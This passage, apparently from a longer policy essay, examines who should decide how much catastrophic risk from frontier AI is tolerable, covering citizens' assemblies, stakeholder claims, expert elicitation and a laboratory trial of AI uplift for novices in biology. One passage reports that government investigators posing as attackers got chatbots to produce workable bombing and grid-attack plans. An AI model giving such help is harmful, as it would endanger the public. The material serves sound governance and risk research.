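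One person can belong to all four groups. A nurse on a dialysis ward knows the equipment, works for a hospital with money at stake, would be in danger in an epidemic, and votes. It still helps to separate the groups' claims because they justify different things. Knowledge is a reason to defer to someone on the facts of her field, but not on how much risk to tolerate. An interest is a reason to listen, since people with something to gain or lose notice consequences that others miss, but a financial interest gives nobody a right to decide about other people's safety. Exposure to harm is a stronger claim. Citizenship gives everyone in a country an equal claim, but usually gives people in other countries none.

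A company that says it has "consulted stakeholders" may have spoken only to customers and competitors. Ziosi and colleagues point out that, at the planning stage, organisations both choose whom to engage and set the criteria for acceptable risk. A group they overlook at that stage may later find the important choices already made.

### The principle that everyone affected should have a say

Some political theorists would give priority to the people exposed to a risk. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces the principle's appeal to the basic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they can hardly control. The principle seems well suited to AI, since Kenyan citizenship gives a farmer no vote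 on a model that a Californian company releases worldwide.

It is hard to work out who the affected people are. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle should cover people whom a decision actually affects, those whom it probably affects, or everyone whom it might affect. Nobody can tell whom a decision will actually affect until it has been made, and the decision depends on who takes part. If a panel sets a strict threshold and the company holds back its model, the decision mainly affects the company and its customers. If the panel sets a loose one, the decision may also affect the victims of a cyber attack. Choosing the panel's members by who is actually affected would therefore require knowing its decision before it met. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), defended the widest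 answer, which avoids this problem by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect.

For frontier AI, that means roughly everyone alive. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then cannot set the boundaries of a decision-making body, which was its original purpose. The paper adds that if the right to take part rests on people's interests, and some have much more at stake than others, it is not obvious that everyone should have an equal right.

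If a model could help start a pandemic, everyone has something to lose, and a principle that left some people out would be mistaken. But a principle that includes all 8 billion people doesn't help fill a panel that might have 20 seats. It also doesn't distinguish someone who might pay slightly more for electricity from someone whose ventilator would lose power.

### People who never chose the risk

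A long dispute about dams produced a more usable test. The World Commission on Dams began in 1998, after a workshop of the opposing sides unanimously recommended it. It had 12 members and 53 funders from government, business and civil society, according to a former commissioner's article, *World Commission on Dams and the Need for a New Development Paradigm*. The commission published its report, *Dams and Development*, in November 2000.

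The World Commission on Dams found that dams produced about a fifth of the world's electricity but had forced 40 to 80 million people to move, almost always to much worse sites, as AlterNet's *How We Lost Our Best Opportunity to Ensure Safer Dams* (2010) recounts. The displaced people often didn't get the water and power. Planners had usually approved a dam if its total benefits exceeded its total costs. The commission considered this unacceptable where benefits and costs were so unequally distributed, according to the Iraqi Civil Society Solidarity Initiative's *Major points from the 2000 Report of the World Commission on Dams*.

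The commission started from people's rights and the risks they would face. It distinguished people who take a risk voluntarily from those who bear it involuntarily. An investor decides how much money to put into a dam and can walk away from a bad project, while a family in the valley faces the flood whatever it decides, and other people manage the danger. According to a summary by the International Institute for Environment and Development, the commission therefore wanted planners to begin by identifying everyone a project might affect and to ensure their informed participation. It said builders should also need the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous people facing relocation.

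The same test narrows the list of stakeholders with a strong claim to help decide how much AI risk is intolerable. Shareholders in an AI company take their risk voluntarily, and so, to a lesser extent, do customers who could stop using its products. A dialysis patient in a city that loses electricity did not choose the risk and can do little to avoid it. She and a competitor of the company are both stakeholders, but her claim to take part in the decision is much stronger.

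The comparison between dams and AI is limited because officials can identify and contact every household a reservoir will flood, but nobody can list the victims of a future cyber attack to ask for their consent. A panel could still identify groups who would suffer badly if an attack caused a blackout, such as patients who depend on electrical equipment, and give seats to organisations that represent them. In an engineered pandemic, almost everyone would be exposed, so the affected community would be much the same as the public.

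The commission also had a rule for harm that crosses borders. If a country on a shared river objects to a dam and an independent panel upholds the objection, the dam should not go ahead. Because the panel must agree, a country cannot block its neighbour's project at will. If a government agency promotes the dam without negotiating in good faith, foreign lenders should stop supporting that agency's projects. A similar rule for AI would let a country without a frontier AI company challenge the release of a model elsewhere. But the dam rule relied on lenders withholding money, and the leading AI companies do not depend on World Bank loans.

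Even for dams, the commission had less influence than its supporters hoped. AlterNet reports that the World Bank took a year to respond and then promoted its own weaker standards. The commission had no power to make lenders respect the strong claim it had given affected people.

### Dividing the work

People with different claims to a say can also play different roles in a decision. Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist who studies risk, and his colleagues developed a three-step procedure for public decisions. Stakeholders first name the values at issue, since they have already thought about what they stand to gain or lose. Experts then estimate how each option would perform on those values. Finally, randomly selected citizens weigh the options using the results of the first two steps. The procedure was often used in West German planning. After a first trial in the United States, Renn and his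 colleagues thought its future there was promising but limited.

For harms that build up across society, Raman and colleagues ask researchers and civil society to evaluate the severity, regulators to set the levels of harm that society will accept, and developers to keep their models within those levels. For sudden catastrophes, they think the developer of a frontier model, rather than the firms that build products on it, should estimate the risk. They also want vulnerable groups and their advocates to help work out how AI might worsen existing problems.

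A threshold for AI-assisted attacks on a power grid shows how the two schemes would work. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as would-be attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the grid, each in under 12 hours. To cause a blackout, attackers would need access and skill as well as a plan. A threshold would also have to account for what they could have found without AI.

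Under Renn's procedure, grid operators, hospitals, AI companies and consumer groups would first list what matters to them, which might include deaths, hours without power, repair costs, and the loss of a tool that defenders could use to find weaknesses before attackers do. Security specialists would estimate how much the model raised the yearly chance of a blackout, engineers how long it would last, and doctors how many people would die. A citizen panel would then compare the options, perhaps an open release, a release to vetted defenders only, and a six-month delay while operators repaired their systems.

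If the government followed Raman and colleagues, academics and consumer groups would assess the damage, a regulator would set the limit, and the company would have to show that its model stayed below it. Renn differs mainly in giving the value judgement to citizens instead of a regulator. A country could combine the two approaches by asking a citizens' panel to recommend a limit and requiring the regulator to adopt it or explain publicly why not.

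Both schemes become harder to apply when the harm crosses borders, because poor countries can absorb less damage than rich ones. Suppose a model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a three-day blackout in each of two countries. In the richer country, hospitals have generators and a week's fuel, and the blackout would kill 50 people. In the poorer one, the fuel lasts a day, and 2,000 people would die. The model therefore adds 0.05 expected deaths a year in the richer country and 2 in the poorer one. Agency A, which tolerates up to one extra expected death a year, would accept the model in the richer country and reject it in the poorer one.

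But it is the same model, and attackers can use it from anywhere. If the richer country's regulator sets the threshold with only its own hospitals in mind, it accepts the risk on the poorer country's behalf. A delegate from the poorer country could at least show the panel the second figure, though the other members could still outvote her.

### How much power a seat gives

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American who had worked on federal programmes for poor city districts, ranked forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people. She called the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, where people can hear and speak but cannot make officials act on what they say. The top three rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

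| Form | What participants can do | Who can overrule them | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Answer questions or comment on a draft | The decision-maker | Tokenism |
| Advisory seat | Question the evidence and argue for a result | The decision-maker | Usually tokenism |
| Joint decision | Vote on the result, or veto it | Nobody, within the agreed rules | Partnership or higher |
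| Citizens' assembly | Hear evidence, deliberate and recommend | Depends on what the authorities promised | Tokenism up to delegated power |

In Seoul, the companies promised to explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders, which commits them to nothing above the tokenism rungs. The dams commission gives the Minashtuk hydropower project in Canada as an example of a real joint decision. The band council of the Montagnais of Lac Saint-Jean, an indigenous community, held 50.1% of the project company, and the utility Hydro-Québec held 49.9%. The community could design the project around its own priorities and was guaranteed a share of the profits.

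Arnstein's ladder measures only power, so the top rung is not always the best. Patients could reasonably demand a vote on how much risk to accept, but a vote on whether a model can write working malware would be of little use to anyone. Her ladder is most useful for spotting organisations that promise influence but only collect comments. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out a newer framework, the Democracy Levels, for evaluating efforts to make decisions about AI more democratic.

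### What companies and pollsters have asked the public

AI companies have run several large exercises in public participation. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, describes the main ones in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026). In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 ordinary Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. This is good evidence that the public can contribute something useful. The exercise had less effect on how Anthropic makes decisions. In January 2026 the company published a new "constitution" for its Claude models, which a small internal team had written with input from the model itself and a handful of outside experts.

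In 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to develop ways of collecting public views on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done. Meta put more effort into deliberation. In 2022 it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. It held two forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants, on questions such as how open chatbots should be with users and how companies should retain data.

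The largest exercise involved no deliberation. In one week of 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Recruiting existing users is fast, but it misses people who avoid the product or cannot get it, and they may also be exposed to its risks. None of the subjects Landemore mentions was a limit on catastrophic risk, and the companies remained free to ignore the answers. In Arnstein's terms, these exercises were consultations, though some were unusually thorough.

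Opinion polls can reach a more representative group, but they require less of participants. Besides the majorities for federal regulation and independent safety standards, Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Because the question combined AI development with data centre construction, someone might support the pause because of a data centre's electricity use without having any view on dangerous models. The poll on safety standards was more informative because it mentioned a drawback, slower development.

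None of these questions asked what chance of a disaster people would accept in return for the benefits of AI, which is the judgement needed to set a threshold. Pollsters could ask this, but the answers would be hard to interpret because few people have had reason to compare a chance of 1 in 10,000 with one of 1 in 1,000,000. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge a proposal.

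### A global assembly on the pace of frontier AI

Citizens' assemblies are meant to give a representative group more time to think. Organisers choose members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and background. Members hear evidence, question specialists and deliberate, often over several weekends, before making recommendations. DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on them, counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide.

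In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed a global assembly to decide how fast the most capable models should advance. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked the US government to back an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang think none of this will be enough, because each company fears losing ground to its rivals, and the United States and China fear losing ground to each other.

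They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem named after a parable by Rousseau. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. They would all rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves to catch a hare only if he stops trusting the others to stay.

Some invented numbers show why trust matters. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each of two companies, racing is worth 2 whatever the other company does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* on average, which is better than racing only if *p* is more than two thirds. Nobody has to force the companies to slow down in this case, but each needs good evidence that the other will.

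Now suppose that racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down is worth 4. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance no longer helps. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. A government that expected lasting military dominance from such a lead might well disagree, and Landemore and Tang's proposal would not solve that problem.

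If the stag hunt is the right comparison, the parties need inspectors who can see inside the companies and a witness all sides trust. The companies have promised to admit inspectors, but they would hire the inspectors themselves and write the thresholds the inspectors apply, which would do little to reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

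Ordinary citizens could not detect a secret training run, so the assembly would still depend on the inspectors. But it could contribute a limit that neither government had written for its own advantage. The two governments might not trust the assembly. Each would want to know who had drawn the lots in the other country, and whether the members from that country could speak freely and go home safely.

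Another problem is that the companies may release several new models while an assembly is still meeting. In an August article, Landemore proposes a three-stage plan. AI models would first question very large numbers of people and produce a draft within months. Participants from around the world would then discuss and revise it online. In the third and slowest stage, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could ratify, amend or replace the revised draft.

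The first stage would rely on the platforms of the companies that the exercise is meant to guide, because only they can reach so many people quickly. Landemore acknowledges that the participants might be unrepresentative and that the models would introduce their own values. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies do not control the process.

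The EU has already combined small assemblies with mass participation. Its Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021 and 2022 had four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens, a website with 5 million visitors and events with 700,000 participants, according to Fortune (2023). Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included cheaper options, such as a network of local dialogues with a common format and a body that would pay existing assemblies to take up questions about AI. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. In its report, the campaign warns that AI policy will otherwise lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash, according to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*.

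A global assembly's conclusions would not be legally binding under Landemore's plan. She hopes they would gain authority over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has, though she concedes that many of its signatories violate it daily. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or computer chips. But that threat would not much worry the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

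Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier suggested replacing or supplementing the appointed members of OpenAI's board with a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world, according to Democracy Without Borders. This would have given citizens more direct power, including the ability to stop a release at OpenAI, but no say over Google or a Chinese developer.

### Whether lay people can judge a technical risk

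Many people, including some respondents to the Oxford and OECD survey, doubt that ordinary citizens know enough to set limits for frontier AI. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, replies that citizens' assemblies should have a limited job. They are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it is willing to accept, and Xiyue argues that this does not ordinarily require them to diagnose an urgent technical incident. An assembly could set the limit in advance and leave specialists to decide whether a model had crossed it.

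Members would still need to understand the specialists' estimates, and the way these are presented can change how serious a risk sounds. An added chance of 2 in 10,000 a year is about 1% over fifty years, which sounds much worse. A fair briefing would give both figures and let specialists who disagree question each other in front of the members.

Whoever writes the briefing for a public panel has a good deal of influence over its decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a representative council of 100 people from across the country, who would spend three months learning about AI and then select three "constitutions" for AI models. Experts from government and industry would compile the council's training materials, and AI companies would supply some of the constitutions to choose from, so the companies could influence both what the members learned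 and what they could choose.

Citizens' assemblies on other subjects have been encouraging, though they don't settle the matter for AI. DemocracyNext reports growing evidence that assemblies produce well-reasoned recommendations and reduce polarisation, but admits that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate is probably the closest comparison, because its 150 members had to learn a good deal of science and economics. They turned the government's emissions target into concrete policy proposals, whereas an assembly on AI risk would have to choose the limit itself and leave others to work out how to meet it. The French case is therefore good evidence that lay people can follow technical briefings, but weaker evidence that they can agree on a tolerable probability of disaster.

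What happens to an assembly's recommendations also varies. President Macron had promised to put the French convention's proposals forward unfiltered, but his government dropped or weakened many of them. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion led to a referendum in 2018, in which about two thirds of voters approved a change to the constitution. The Irish members had no more formal power than the French ones, but voters could turn their recommendation into law.

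An assembly usually disbands once it has reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on random selection and deliberation, and calls for more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. This matters for setting a threshold because a company could wait until the assembly had disbanded and then ask for a looser limit. Patients' associations, trade unions and consumer groups would still be around to object, although their members are not chosen to represent the whole population.

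## Why knowledge of frontier AI is not enough

A regulator or a citizens' panel can decide how much risk to tolerate, but somebody still has to tell it how large the risk is. Raman and colleagues think the people who build and test AI models are too narrow a group to do this alone. They strongly recommend involving people whose expertise lies outside frontier AI, and even outside "the risk area itself", such as experts in national security, environmental science and human rights. A panel on AI-assisted biological weapons would therefore need more than AI researchers and biologists.

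The Berkeley report makes this recommendation in a single sentence, after noting that nobody agrees on how to estimate the likelihood or severity of the worst outcomes. The argument connecting the two is mostly implicit, but it probably runs as follows. A model's capabilities cause harm only through a chain of events. Someone has to try to misuse the model and succeed, and the damage then depends on what happens next and how well people respond. AI researchers' tests mainly measure the first link, what the model can do. If the later links affect the size of the risk as much as the first, a panel needs people who study them.

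Medical regulators already work with such chains. Raman and colleagues give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm the patient, and how many patients use the device. An engineer could estimate the first likelihood but would need a doctor to estimate the second.

Expertise in the risk area may not be enough either, for the same reason. A biologist may know how many people a pathogen would infect, but not who might release it or what would happen to food supplies afterwards. National security specialists study possible attackers, environmental scientists study how damage spreads and how long it lasts, and human rights specialists study harms other than death.

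### How errors multiply along the chain

Suppose a panel is considering a model that could help people carry out a certain kind of attack. Specialists expect 0.5 attempts a year, or one every two years, and think a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The model would raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%. Multiplying the three figures gives the expected deaths per year:

- without the model: 0.5 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 50
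- with the model: 0.5 × 0.03 × 10,000 = 150

AI testers can help measure the rise from 1% to 3%, but they have no special knowledge of the other two figures. The next table shows what happens if both are ten times too high or too low.

| Attempts a year | Deaths per success | Expected deaths without the model | Expected deaths with it | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
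| 0.5 | 10,000 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |

The model triples the risk in every row, so the testers would report the same result each time. But tenfold errors in both attempts and deaths change the total a hundredfold, far more than the model's threefold effect. Agency A, which tolerates up to one extra expected death a year, would accept the model in the first row and reject it in the other two.

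The errors could also cancel out if the specialists overestimated attempts and underestimated deaths by the same factor. The panel could not know this without studying both.

Someone would have to know roughly which row of the table applied even if the threshold were a ratio, such as a ban on any model that triples the chance of success. AI testers could apply a ratio without help, but it doesn't show the number of deaths, as in Koessler and colleagues' comparison of heart attacks and sharks.

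*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates expected deaths from an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. The model has six parts: how many people have a relevant background, what share of them could do the laboratory work, what share the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. The baseline estimate is 2,000 expected deaths a year. It rises to 14,000 if AI gives strong help with both laboratory work and planning and nobody adds safeguards.

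In that scenario, about ten times as many people can do the laboratory work, but the yearly chance of an epidemic is only seven times as high, because Righetti assumes that most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained biologists are. Someone who looked only at capability would have overestimated the increase.

The uncertainty is much larger than either change. The 90% range for the baseline runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year, a factor of about 240. Righetti attributes the wide ranges to uncertainty about how many trained biologists might turn to terrorism and how deadly the worst epidemics would be. More tests of language models would not answer either question.

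Six numbers are also a great simplification. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk modelling for frontier AI as still at an early stage compared with other safety-critical fields. Researchers don't yet know how to combine capability tests, records of how people use models, incident reports and trials with human volunteers into one estimate. Ziosi and colleagues say the people working on this should include specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, as well as the companies' own modellers.

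### Specialists who can understand one another

The estimates for each link have to fit together, so putting a specialist in charge of each one is not enough. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two relevant kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as growing cells or training a language model. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field's problems fluently with the people who work in it, without being able to do the work. People acquire it by talking with specialists over a long time. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in a written test physicists could not reliably tell his answers from a specialist's.

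A panel needs contributory experts, who know where an estimate comes from and how it could be wrong. It also needs interactional experts, who can check that estimates from different fields describe the same thing before the panel multiplies them. Suppose the AI testers measured success among people in a fully equipped laboratory, while the security specialists counted everyone who might attempt an attack in a garage. The 3% and the 0.5 would then refer to different attackers, and their product would be meaningless. A virologist who understood AI testing, or a tester who understood laboratories, would probably notice the mismatch, but other members might accept both figures out of politeness.

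The panel may need only a few people who can move between fields. But interactional expertise takes months or years to develop, so a panel that meets for a few days has to recruit people who already have it.

### A trial with 153 laboratory novices

In early 2025, AI models did extremely well on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. These results did not show that a beginner with such a model could do an expert's laboratory work.

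*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

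The difference is not statistically significant, but that does not mean the models were useless. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

This trial is good evidence that domain experts must help design tests of dangerous capabilities. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, considered the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Designing the trial required knowing which laboratory skills mattered, what counted as success and what a written test would miss. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which an AI researcher with a set of exam questions would not have discovered. The reason may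 be that handling cells without contaminating them is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The experts' advice was far from perfect, though. The tasks proved considerably harder than the experts and pilot tests had suggested. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. So few succeeded that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

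The trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, and that warning matters more now than when they wrote it. The trial is more useful as an example of how to test for this danger than as a measure of the danger from models in December 2026.

### What 272 AI risk experts expect

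A trial of this kind covers only part of one chain. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to cover many whole chains by asking 272 experts for their overall judgement of 24 kinds of AI risk, including cyber attacks, discrimination and environmental harm. The experts came from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries.

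The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most prominent participant. The three rounds took place from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, and again assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

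If nothing changed, participants on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21.0% for weapons and cyber attacks. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10%: those two, plus environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. All 24 stayed at or above 5%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding these figures together, because the categories overlap.

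The researchers asked 272 experts to estimate how probable the harms were, but not how much risk society should accept, so the study doesn't show that the experts found these risks intolerable. The researchers themselves wrote that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", and they repeat the point in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, their page about the study. In the paper, they also call 10% a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold.

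The label is reasonable for disasters that kill a great many people. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, roughly 2,000 times the limit that British nuclear inspectors apply to accidents killing 100 people or more. But the study defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Righetti values a death at about $8.75 million, following an American government figure. At that rate, a million deaths equal nearly $9 trillion in losses, almost 90 times the $100 billion threshold. Two participants who both answered 15% could therefore have had very different disasters in mind.

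The results give some support for involving a wider range of experts. Environmental harm and inequality stayed above 10% even with precautions, and the usual tests of dangerous capabilities measure neither. Participants also thought the information, finance and national security sectors were the most vulnerable, and people who work there may know more about those sectors' weak points than AI researchers do.

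However, most participants were not the outsiders whom Raman and colleagues want to involve. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. A climate scientist who had never worked on AI would probably have been ineligible. The 12% figure for environmental harm with precautions is therefore mainly the opinion of AI risk specialists who said they knew about the environment. The study is also not fully independent of the Berkeley report, because four of the report's five authors are among the study's many contributing authors.

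### Whether people outside AI can keep up with it

Specialists in other fields may badly misjudge AI because it changes so quickly, as some already have. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Both groups expected language models to take until 2030 to reach certain capabilities that would increase the risk of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that some models reached them within months. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched a group of top virologists on a troubleshooting test.

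The best reply is that outside experts can estimate what would follow if a model reached a certain level, and leave AI testers to report when one does, without having to predict AI's progress. In the same survey, the median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team on the virology test. A panel could have used that estimate whether the model arrived in 2025 or 2030.

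This reply fails if the specialists misunderstand what the test measures. The o3 model met their condition, but it was also one of the models in the laboratory trial, where AI made no significant difference to novices' success on the core tasks. A high score on a written test may have been weaker evidence of danger than the specialists assumed, although the trial was too small to show that they were wrong, and novices are not the only possible attackers. Specialists who knew more about AI testing might have chosen a better condition.

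Such estimates also go out of date. METR notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the laboratory trial. It suggests holding such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. That could work for a model whose developer can tighten its safeguards later, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

### When experts disagree by a factor of 200

Even specialists who understand AI may disagree so widely about catastrophe that their estimates are of little use. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they came out. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, usually on subjects they have no special training in.

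| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who presumably knew the laboratory work best, made the worst predictions. The groups were small, so chance may explain some of the difference. Experts may also forget how hard their work is for beginners.

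Respondents disagreed much more about the danger itself. Parry and colleagues asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. Suppose a new model would raise the risk by a tenth. The added chance would be 0.5 in 100,000 if the risk is now 0.005%, and 100 in 100,000 if it is 1%. Agency B, whose limit is 1 in 100,000, would therefore accept the model if it asked an expert who gave the lower estimate and reject it if it asked one who gave the higher.

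But excluding the experts would not remove the uncertainty. A panel without them would still need an estimate, and whoever supplied it would be picking a number from the same wide range without telling anyone. Evidence can also reduce disagreement. When 65 of the original 77 respondents answered again after the trial, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the range became notably narrower.

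The predictions also suggest that domain experts could identify the links in the chain and the evidence about each, while superforecasters could help put numbers on them. Righetti had six subject experts and five superforecasters review the bioterrorism model and give their own estimates. Their median for expected deaths with strong AI help was 8,000 a year, compared with Righetti's 14,000. That is fairly close for such a speculative subject, although the reviewers' 90% range ran from 550 to 250,000.

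However, agreement does not guarantee accuracy. The respondents to the second survey had seen one another's predictions as well as the results, so some may have moved towards the group. A year without an outbreak would be consistent with both a 0.2% forecast and a 1% forecast. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a reasonable time, and their skill may not extend to disasters that have never happened. If the range stays very wide, the panel has to rely on a safety margin.

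### Adding evidence as well as opinions

A sceptic might say that more disciplines would just add more opinions. If nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack, a criminologist and a historian may only add two more guesses, and averaging the panel's guesses could make the result look more reliable than it is. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against real events. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision.

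A panel can reduce this problem by asking each specialist which link she knows about and what evidence she has. Some links have a lot of evidence behind them. For example, Righetti estimated the deaths from an epidemic partly from research on outbreaks since 1600. For other links, specialists can help collect new evidence. METR says that researchers used to disagree sharply about what novices could do in a laboratory without AI, and the trial gave them a baseline. The trial cost $1.9 million, while METR puts the cost of two leading written biology tests at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The main obstacle was finding capable staff, since the trial took four people more than a year.

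Asking for evidence works less well when there is none to collect. Nobody can run a trial to find out how many people would try to start an epidemic if they could get help from an AI model. Terrorists have never caused an epidemic, so estimates depend on comparisons with other crimes and on judgement. A criminologist's guess may be better than an AI researcher's, but the panel would struggle to tell how much better.

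A strict demand for data could also exclude people who can identify a harm but not estimate its size. Suppose a panel agrees that an attack would kill 10,000 people, and a human rights lawyer points out that governments have often responded to attacks by detaining uninvolved people. She may have no figure for how many people would be detained. But if she is right, the panel has left out a harm that follows from the attack, and better estimates of the steps it has already considered would not correct the omission.

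## What national security experts contribute

National security specialists can help estimate who would try to misuse a model and how often, which laboratory trials cannot measure. An AI developer sees what its customers ask for and sometimes catches a criminal that way, but it does not normally know which governments or groups are preparing attacks, what they hope to gain, or why they have not attacked already. Intelligence agencies learn these things by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and studying earlier attacks, and they keep most of what they learn secret.

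Analysts combine this material in a threat assessment, a judgement about what particular adversaries want, what they can do and how likely they are to act. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes some of its assessments. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028, draws on classified intelligence as well as industry knowledge, academic work and open sources.

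According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile groups, but highly likely to make those groups faster and more efficient and let them attack on a larger scale. British intelligence analysts share a probability scale on which "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90% and "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%. If the NCSC used the words this way, it allowed at least a one-in-four chance that AI would fundamentally change attackers' goals. That is more than many readers would guess, so a panel using the assessment would need to know the scale.

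### From a capability to a risk

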